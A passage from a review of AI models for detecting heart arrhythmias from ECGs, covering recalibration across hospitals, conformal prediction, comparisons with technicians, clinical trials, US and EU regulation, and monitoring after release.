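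If two hospitals differ only in prevalence, a model from one can be corrected for the other by rescaling its predicted odds. Moving from 10% prevalence to 1% changes the odds of fibrillation from 1 to 9 to 1 to 99, so the hospital with 1% prevalence should divide the odds of each prediction by 11. A prediction of 50% (odds of 1 to 1) becomes 1 in 12, or about 8%. The correction requires an estimate of local prevalence, but no labelled cases to train a new classifier. It fails if the hospital's ECG machines also change the scores.

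*A Vision Transformer for ECG-Based Detection of Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction* (2026) shows the effect of recalibrating a model that detects weak pumping of the heart, not an arrhythmia. On 4,092 external patients, the mean predicted risk was 28.4%, but only 8.7% had the condition. The predictions were too high because the researchers had shown the model extra positive cases during training. Platt scaling, fitted at the original hospital, lowered the mean prediction to 8.6% and the Brier score (the average squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, 0 or 1) from 0.121 to 0.061. The AUROC stayed at 0.878, and the model flagged exactly the same patients after the researchers converted the threshold to the new scale.

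The original hospital's correction worked because the error came mainly from the training procedure, which affected predictions at both sites. It may not work when the recording equipment causes the error. In *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026), frozen encoders for blood-cell images had an ECE of 0.004 on familiar scanners and 0.348 on new ones. A correction fitted on the familiar scanners reduced the ECE on new scanners only to 0.308, while one fitted with labels from the new scanners reduced it to 0.070. A small labelled set from each scanner was enough for a useful correction. These results may not carry over to ECGs, but they support fitting the correction locally.

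A small local sample can correct a large error, but not precisely. If the condition is rare and the sample has 20 cases, chance alone makes the odds uncertain by a factor of at least 1.5, so a corrected probability of 10% could really be anywhere from about 7% to 15%. With 200 cases, the range would narrow to about 9% to 11%. Fitting only the shift b and leaving a at 1 is safer with few cases, because there is then only one number to estimate.

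Few studies of arrhythmia models report calibration. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiography for Prediction of Sudden Cardiac Death*, a review that also covers dangerous ventricular arrhythmias, found that only three of 20 studies reported it. *Artificial Intelligence Applied to Electrocardiograms Recorded in Sinus Rhythm* found that only a minority did. In one study from that second review, a model greatly overestimated the risk of new atrial fibrillation in a low-risk group, and adjusting for the group's lower baseline risk substantially improved its calibration.

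There is even less evidence on pretrained ECG models at new sites. Nolin-Lapalme and colleagues compared DeepECG's self-supervised and supervised versions using a weighted Brier score. The self-supervised version's score was better by 0.013 on both PTB-XL and MIMIC-IV, mainly because of its predictions for rhythm and poor blood supply. This suggests that pretraining can help, but comparing two models at the same sites does not measure how much either model's calibration worsened outside Montreal. A Brier score also improves when a model better separates positive from negative ECGs, so the gain may not be due to calibration alone.

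### Letting the model abstain

A detector with two thresholds can raise an alarm for high scores, clear low scores and send the rest to a person. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026) describes the general method, called selective prediction, in which a model abstains when its uncertainty is above a limit. Abstaining more often should make the remaining predictions more accurate, but it also gives staff more cases to read.

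The detector in the screening example could use the 99.9% specificity threshold to raise alarms and the 80% threshold to clear people. Of the 10,000 people, it would flag 53 (43 of them correctly) and clear 7,922 (including two with fibrillation). Staff would have to read the other 2,025 ECGs, 55 of which show fibrillation. If they read them all correctly, the hospital would miss two cases instead of ten and have ten false alarms instead of 495.

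This arrangement assumes that the detector makes most of its mistakes on ECGs with middling scores. A network can also assign a high probability to the wrong answer when an ECG is unlike anything in its training data. A common safeguard is to run several versions of the network and measure how much they disagree, but this won't flag an unfamiliar ECG if every version gives it a 99% probability of normal rhythm.

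*Robust Remote ECG Monitoring under Energy Constraints* (2026) tested separate programs that check for unfamiliar inputs before the classifier runs. An autoencoder compresses an ECG, reconstructs it and flags it if the reconstruction is poor. It misses an unfamiliar disease when it reconstructs the ECG accurately. Deep SVDD learns to place familiar ECGs close to a central point and flags those that land far away. Noise can be easier to detect than a new disease because it disrupts the structure of the whole signal.

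The study withheld diagnoses such as heart attack, so it did not test unfamiliar arrhythmias. An autoencoder could have trouble detecting these if each beat looks normal and only the spacing between beats changes. A hospital should therefore test the safeguard on the rhythms it expects to see, as well as on noisy recordings.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a model's probabilities into a set of possible diagnoses and limits how often the set leaves out the correct one. *Hierarchical Conformal Classification* (2025) describes the standard version, which works as follows:

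1. Set aside n labelled ECGs that played no part in training, called the calibration set.
2. For each one, calculate a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct label.
3. Choose an acceptable error rate α, and sort the scores from lowest to highest. The cut-off q is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. For a new ECG, include every label whose own score is at most q.

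With 20 calibration ECGs and an error rate of 10%, the position is 21 × 0.9 = 18.9, so q is the 19th score. If q is 0.85, the set includes every label with a probability of at least 0.15. An ECG with probabilities of 0.60 for fibrillation, 0.30 for flutter and 0.10 for normal rhythm gets the set {fibrillation, flutter}. The hospital could accept sets with one label and send all other ECGs to a cardiologist. In *Conformal Prediction Improves Acute Myocardial Infarction Identification From 12-Lead ECGs*, Dzikowicz, Garcia and colleagues used a similar arrangement for heart attacks, with three outcomes: high risk, low risk and uncertain.

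The set is guaranteed to contain the correct label with probability at least 1 − α, however poor the model is, but a poor model produces larger sets. The guarantee also has three limits that matter when labels are scarce.

Conformal prediction guarantees coverage, the share of prediction sets that contain the correct label, only on average over the calibration sets a hospital might have drawn. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) points out that an unlucky calibration set can still give poor coverage. With 20 calibration ECGs and a 90% target, about one calibration set in 20 would give a true coverage below 78%. With 200 ECGs, about one in 20 would give a coverage below 86%.

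The coverage guarantee also averages over all diagnoses. If 99% of people have a normal rhythm, a method could reach 90% coverage without ever including fibrillation. *Conformal prediction with macro-coverage guarantees* (2026) notes that a separate guarantee for each label avoids this but is hard to meet when labels have few calibration cases. By the formula in step 3, guaranteeing 99% coverage for third-degree heart block requires at least 99 calibration ECGs that show it. With fewer, the method has to include heart block in every set. At PTB-XL's rate, finding 99 would require reading about 135,000 ECGs.

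Finally, the calibration ECGs and the new ones must be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their statistical properties. *Safe and reliable transport of prediction models to new healthcare settings* identifies this assumption as critical to the method's reliability. ECGs from another hospital usually violate this assumption, and differences between patients can too. *Making Conformal Predictors Robust in Healthcare Settings* (Chatterjee, Razin and colleagues, 2026) found this with seizures in brain recordings, where calibrating for each patient raised coverage by more than 20 percentage points with prediction sets of similar size.

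An adaptive version relaxes the assumption by adjusting the cut-off as correct labels arrive. *ConformalShift* (Vashagh and Vashagh, 2026) tested one on heartbeats from MIT-BIH and INCART. Its monitor gives each beat a set of possible types, using a separate cut-off for each type, and aims to leave out the correct type for 10% of the beats of each type. When a set leaves out the correct type, the monitor raises that type's cut-off by 0.072, and when a set includes it, the monitor lowers the cut-off by 0.008, so the changes balance when one set in ten is wrong.

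The two classifiers were based on decision trees, not pretrained networks. In the table, a rescued beat is a ventricular beat that the classifier got wrong but whose correct label was in the conformal set.

| Dataset and classifier | Coverage, all beats | Coverage, ventricular beats | Average labels per set | Missed ventricular beats rescued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT-BIH, Extra Trees | 94% | 97% | 1.55 | 70% |
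| MIT-BIH, HistGradientBoosting | 95% | 92% | 1.22 | 73% |
| INCART, Extra Trees | 96% | 97% | 1.36 | 77% |
| INCART, HistGradientBoosting | 94% | 94% | 1.15 | 63% |

The monitor recovered most of the ventricular beats that the classifiers missed, but it also gave many ambiguous results. If every set had one or two labels, the first row would mean that 55% of beats had two. At that rate, 55,000 beats in a 24-hour Holter recording of 100,000 would need further review.

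The order in which the correct labels arrive also matters. Vashagh and Vashagh simulated an attack that only rearranged genuine earlier beats and their labels, and it made the monitor drop the ventricular label from four of six rescued beats (Wilson interval 30% to 90%).

The greater obstacle for a hospital with few labels is supplying the feedback used in the experiment. The monitor received the correct label for every beat after only two or four more beats, which is a few seconds at a normal heart rate. No cardiologist could label beats that fast. The results therefore do not show how well the monitor would work if experts checked only a small sample of beats, hours or days later.

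## Clinical studies and regulatory requirements

Almost all the evidence on pretrained ECG models comes from stored recordings, which can't show whether a doctor will trust an alarm or whether acting on it will prevent a stroke. Some commercial arrhythmia detectors have been tested beyond stored recordings, but their results provide little evidence about self-supervised pretraining.

### What each kind of study can show

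A retrospective test runs a model on stored ECGs. It is quick and can include many examples of a rare rhythm, and several models can be tested on the same recordings. The review *Foundation models for cardiovascular diseases and medicine* (2026) reports that ECGFounder had a higher F1 than practising cardiologists across 20 conditions on an external test set. That test measured how accurately the ECGs were read, but not how using the model would affect patients.

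In a silent trial, the model analyzes new ECGs as they arrive, but clinicians don't see its output. The hospital learns how often leads are missing, how long results take and how many alarms staff would face each day, with no risk to patients. The hospital could also run a pretrained detector alongside one trained from scratch, which would be a good practical test of what pretraining adds. *DeepECG*, a presentation from the Montreal Heart Institute (Avram, 2025), describes running several models in this "shadow mode" while the version under study stays fixed.

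In a prospective accuracy study, researchers fix the model and its threshold before enrolling patients, then check every result against an independent test. For intermittent atrial fibrillation, this could be an ECG patch worn for two weeks. Patients with negative model results must wear the patch too, because otherwise the cases the model missed would go undetected.

A randomised trial assigns patients or clinicians by chance to a group with the model's output or a group without it. It can show whether the output itself leads to more diagnoses, different treatment or fewer strokes. Both groups need the same monitors, because if only the AI group wears a patch, the trial measures the combined effect of the patch and the AI.

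According to the review *Artificial Intelligence for Prediction and Detection of Atrial Fibrillation from Sinus-Rhythm Electrocardiograms* (2026), most atrial fibrillation studies are still retrospective and use data from a single health system.

### DeepRhythmAI compared with technicians

*Artificial intelligence for direct-to-physician reporting of ambulatory electrocardiography* is the largest comparison of AI with ECG technicians. It tested DeepRhythmAI, a model from the Polish company Medicalgorithmics, on 14,606 American recordings from 2016 to 2019. Technicians had already read these recordings in their routine work, with help from an older rule-based program.

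Researchers selected 5,235 short strips in which the model, the technicians or both had marked a rhythm. Seventeen panels of three experts, most of them cardiologists, labelled the strips without knowing the source of the marks. The table gives the results for the arrhythmias the study classed as critical. "Correct alarms" is the positive predictive value.

| Arrhythmia | Sensitivity, AI | Sensitivity, technicians | Correct alarms, AI | Correct alarms, technicians |
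|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atrial fibrillation, 30 s or more | 99.1% | 90.5% | 82.3% | 88.9% |
| Fast rhythm from above the ventricles, 30 s or more | 97.3% | 62.9% | 70.6% | 65.8% |
| Ventricular tachycardia, 10 s or more | 98.0% | 64.4% | 27.2% | 67.7% |
| Third-degree heart block | 96.4% | 52.6% | 51.2% | 76.3% |
| Pause of 3.5 s or more | 100% | 80.6% | 65.7% | 91.2% |
| All critical arrhythmias | 98.6% | 80.3% | 71.3% | 82.7% |

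The model missed a critical arrhythmia in 3.2 per 1,000 patients, compared with 44.3 per 1,000 for the technicians. A miss meant overlooking every episode of that arrhythmia in the recording. The technicians did worst relative to the model on recordings of eight days or more, which is consistent with people tiring or running short of time, although the estimates for shorter recordings are imprecise.

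If confusing one critical arrhythmia with another doesn't count as an error, the model had a higher false-positive rate over full recordings than the technicians (6.3% vs. 2.3%), but it missed fewer diagnoses (2.3 vs. 39.4 per 1,000 patients). Replacing the technicians with the model would therefore avoid about 37 missed diagnoses per 1,000 patients and add about 40 false positives.

The paper's discussion gives a higher rate of false alarms, one in six recordings for the model and one in 14 for the technicians. These figures match the median daily rates (12 and 5 per 1,000 patient-days) multiplied by the average recording length of 14 days, whereas 6.3% would be one in 16. Either figure could understate the work for doctors, because the researchers took at most one strip per arrhythmia from each patient for each method, and a noisy recording can set off the same false alarm many times.

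The study probably overestimates sensitivity for both the model and the technicians, since it could not count arrhythmias that both missed. This does not change which did better. The technicians knew each patient's age, sex and reason for monitoring, while the model did not, so they were not at a disadvantage in that respect. Medicalgorithmics staff took part in the study, but its steering group met without them.

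The study was large but retrospective. The recordings were several years old, and no doctor used the model's output to treat a patient. The paper concludes that the model could safely replace technicians, but a prospective trial would have to confirm that doctors who receive the model's reports make good decisions.

The study is also weak evidence for self-supervised pretraining. Medicalgorithmics pretrained the main parts of DeepRhythmAI on 1.7 million five-minute ECG strips, then fine-tuned them on 60,549 shorter ones. The paper does not state whether the pretraining used labels. It mentions self-supervised methods only for a separate component that recognises long pauses, and it does not test a version without pretraining. In any case, results from fine-tuning on about 60,000 strips are a poor guide to what a hospital could achieve with a few hundred.

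*Evaluation of an Ambulatory ECG Analysis Platform Using Deep Neural Networks* (2022) compared cardiologists using an AI platform with electrophysiologists using a conventional one. Both groups read the same 1,000 Holter recordings from three hospitals. The AI platform was non-inferior at finding a major rhythm abnormality, meaning that any loss of accuracy stayed within an accepted margin. For atrial fibrillation, it had 98% sensitivity and 98% specificity, compared with 91% and 100% for the conventional platform. Different doctors used the two platforms, so the software may not explain all of the difference.

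### Prospective and randomised trials

The clearest prospective results are about choosing who should wear a monitor. The review *Stroke prevention in atrial fibrillation* describes a trial of 1,003 people in which an AI model used ECGs to identify those at high risk of undiagnosed atrial fibrillation. In the high-risk group, AI-guided screening found fibrillation in 10.6% of people, compared with 3.6% under usual care, or one extra case for every 14 people. In the low-risk group, the figures were 2.4% and 0.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. Because the trial was not randomised, other differences between the screened patients and those under usual care may have contributed to the results.

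This kind of model usually learns from labels. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine* (2026) describes a landmark example that was trained on nearly 650,000 ECGs to detect intermittent fibrillation from ECGs recorded during normal rhythm. This task differs from detecting an arrhythmia that is visible on the trace.

*Active Monitoring for AtriaL FIbrillation (AMALFI)* is the protocol for a randomised trial in Britain that looks for arrhythmias visible on the ECG. Participants wear a patch at home, an algorithm from the company iRhythm searches the recording, and technicians check what it finds. The algorithm was trained on 91,232 ECG records. In an earlier test, its F1 was 0.837, compared with an average of 0.780 for cardiologists. But the trial compares screening with usual care, so its result will reflect the patch, the algorithm and the technicians together. *Artificial Intelligence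 Applied to Electrocardiograms Recorded in Sinus Rhythm* lists the related ongoing trials DEEP-AF, on finding people at risk earlier, and REGAL, on long-term monitoring with smartwatches.

Larger randomised trials have tested AI for heart attacks, and they show why accuracy and benefit to patients need separate tests. ARISE randomly assigned 43,994 emergency patients to have their ECGs read by AI or to receive usual care. The American College of Cardiology's *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Rapid Identification of ST-Elevation Myocardial Infarction With Electrocardiogram* (2023) reports that the AI shortened the time from the ECG to arrival at the catheter laboratory, where doctors reopen blocked arteries. RAPIDx AI tested AI advice on suspected heart attacks in 12 Australian hospitals. The European Society of Cardiology (2024) reported that doctors prescribed recommended drugs more often,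 but cardiovascular deaths, heart attacks and unplanned readmissions did not fall within six months.

### Pretrained models in clinical use

A brief search in 2026 found no completed prospective test of ECGFounder, ECG-FM, HuBERT-ECG or DeepECG on arrhythmias. The search consisted of one query each in PubMed Central and arXiv, two web searches and follow-up searches on the Montreal trials, so it could have missed a small or recent study.

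DeepECG is the closest to such a test. Its developers at the Montreal Heart Institute are running HEART-AI, a randomised trial with a planned enrolment of 16,160 patients. According to the trial's entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, *Harnessing ECG Artificial Intelligence for Rapid Treatment and Accurate Identification*, doctors will see DeepECG's reading, which covers arrhythmias. Randomisation determines only whether they also see a score for structural heart disease from another model, ECHONeXT. The main outcome is the time to diagnosis of structural disease, so HEART-AI could succeed without showing that DeepECG improves the detection of any arrhythmia.

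Avram's presentation also reports a pilot on structural disease in which diagnoses rose from 241 to 453 in a year. The slides list this as a 188% increase, but the increase is 88%, since 453 is 188% of 241. The chart of diagnosis times is labelled "anticipated", so the reported fall from 210 to 30 days for high-risk patients appears to be a projection.

A second Montreal trial, DAISEA-ECG, comes closer to testing arrhythmia detection in practice. It will give family doctors both DeepECG's reading and the ECHONeXT score. Power's trial listing, *Artificial Intelligence Software for Heart Disease*, describes a stepped-wedge design, in which every practice starts without the AI and switches to it at a randomly chosen time. The main outcome is the share of patients referred among those who need a heart specialist or an ultrasound. Doctors could raise this share by referring almost everyone, so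 the number of unnecessary referrals will matter as much. The trial was not yet enrolling, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Deployment and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Software for Electrocardiogram Analysis and Management*.

Tests on stored data suggest that pretrained models need a local trial before clinical use. *Leveraging ECG foundation models in critical care* used bedside recordings from intensive care patients in Amsterdam, the setting where a clinical alarm would operate. Physicians labelled 600 ten-second segments for the test. A public version of ECG-FM, already fine-tuned to classify rhythms, had an F1 of only 0.52 for atrial fibrillation. After the researchers fine-tuned ECG-FM on PTB-XL and part of CSN, the F1 rose to 0.82 without any labels from Amsterdam.

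Nurses in the unit record each patient's rhythm about once an hour, so the researchers also used these notes as easily obtained labels for 8,500 ECG segments from 119 other patients. Adding the segments to the training data helped the model find more cases but lowered its precision. Some labels were probably wrong, because a rhythm can change between the nurse's observation and the matched recording.

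In *ECG foundation models for cardiovascular screening*, Goelz, Lang and colleagues (2026) found another kind of failure when they tested models on ECGs from 43 professional footballers. They had fine-tuned ECG-FM, HuBERT-ECG and ECGFounder on 87,662 ECGs from a public competition. Each model found at least 16 of the 18 cases labelled "sinus bradycardia", a slow normal rhythm, but none of the 17 labelled simply "bradycardia". The models seem to have learned how the training hospitals used the two terms. A silent trial would expose such a mismatch before it affected anyone's care.

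Some newer work is prospective only in how it collects data. TrialX lists a multi-centre registry that will enrol patients having ECGs and use their data to develop a foundation model for arrhythmias and other conditions. Testing that model in care would be a further step. According to HMP Global Learning Network, ECG-CLIP's developers acknowledge that their model, the one with the 91% reduction in labels, also still needs prospective trials.

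### How clinicians act on the output

How much higher sensitivity helps patients depends on how doctors respond to the alarms. Only 27% of DeepRhythmAI's alarms for ventricular tachycardia were correct, so a doctor would reject nearly three for every one confirmed. A doctor who gets used to rejecting alarms may reject a real one, a problem known as alarm fatigue.

In the study, the model found 98.0% of cases and the technicians found 64.4%. If doctors accepted every true case the technicians reported, the model would lose its advantage only if they dismissed about a third or more of its true alarms (1 − 64.4/98.0 = 34%). Nobody has measured how many they would dismiss, because the panels labelled strips for research and did not review a normal day's alarms.

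Over-reliance is the opposite error, in which a doctor accepts a wrong reading. Eklund Gustafsson, Platonov and colleagues report in *Improving Arrhythmia Diagnostics in Primary Care* that widely used automatic ECG readings often misclassify atrial fibrillation and flutter, and that patients often receive unnecessary anticoagulants as a result. These drugs prevent strokes but can cause serious bleeding. A more accurate model would make fewer such errors, but doctors might check its readings less carefully.

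A trial could measure over-reliance by having doctors read ECGs on which the model is wrong, with and without its output. It would need to count corrected errors as well as new ones, since the same output can lead a doctor to correct one diagnosis and get another wrong. These effects have not been measured for pretrained arrhythmia models.

### What US and EU regulators require

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that diagnoses arrhythmias from ECGs as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that advises doctors, but not software that analyses a signal such as an ECG. Manufacturers usually seek 510(k) clearance, which requires showing that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. A new type of device with low or moderate risk can use the De Novo route. Neither route necessarily requires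 a randomised trial, so clearance does not mean that a product has improved patients' health.

The FDA clears a product for a stated use. An encoder such as ECG-FM has no such use until a developer adds a classifier and specifies the rhythms, patients and recording devices the resulting detector is for. Clearance of one detector would not extend to others built on the same encoder.

In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation puts software that informs diagnosis in class IIa or higher, depending on the harm a wrong decision could cause. An independent organisation called a notified body must assess the software before it is sold. A hospital that builds a detector for its own patients can avoid this assessment if, among other conditions, no equivalent product on the market meets those patients' needs. The hospital must still document the detector's safety and performance.

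The EU's AI Act adds duties for AI that needs a notified body's assessment, including rules on training data, record-keeping and human oversight. It requires makers to help users stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. These duties were originally due to apply to medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay of up to a year.

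Updates are a particular issue for pretrained models because developers may want to retrain them on each hospital's ECGs. US law lets the FDA approve planned changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan, in which the maker describes the changes, explains how it will test them and assesses their risks. A plan might allow retraining on ECGs from a new recorder, provided that sensitivity for atrial fibrillation stays above a set level on a fixed test set. Changes outside the plan may need a new application. The AI Act also accepts changes that the maker specified at the first assessment, but the notified body may still have to review them under the EU's medical device rules.

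Public documents often leave out what a hospital with few labels would want to know. The federal rule on 510(k) summaries requires a description of the device, its intended use and a brief account of the tests supporting the application, but not the size of the training set, the source of the labels or the pretraining method. The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 encouraged makers to publish a "model card" with more of this information. The EU requires a public summary of safety and performance only for implants and class III devices, the highest-risk group, so many ECG programs have none.

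### Monitoring after release

Makers must report serious incidents in both jurisdictions, and EU rules also require them to collect performance data throughout a device's life. Incident reports reveal false alarms better than missed arrhythmias. A doctor notices a wrong alarm, but a patient whose fibrillation goes undetected may have a stroke years later that nobody connects with the ECG.

Continuous checks against doctors' readings could find such misses sooner. The Montreal platform is designed to track performance for each diagnosis and send an alert if it falls by more than 10% over three days. According to Avram, the institute handles 100,000 ECGs a year, or about 820 every three days. At the rates in PTB-XL, about 57 of these would show atrial fibrillation, enough to reveal a large drop in sensitivity. An average of only 0.6 would show third-degree heart block, and more than half of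 three-day periods would have no cases. A hospital would have to pool cases over months or with other hospitals to notice that its detector had stopped working for the rarest rhythms.
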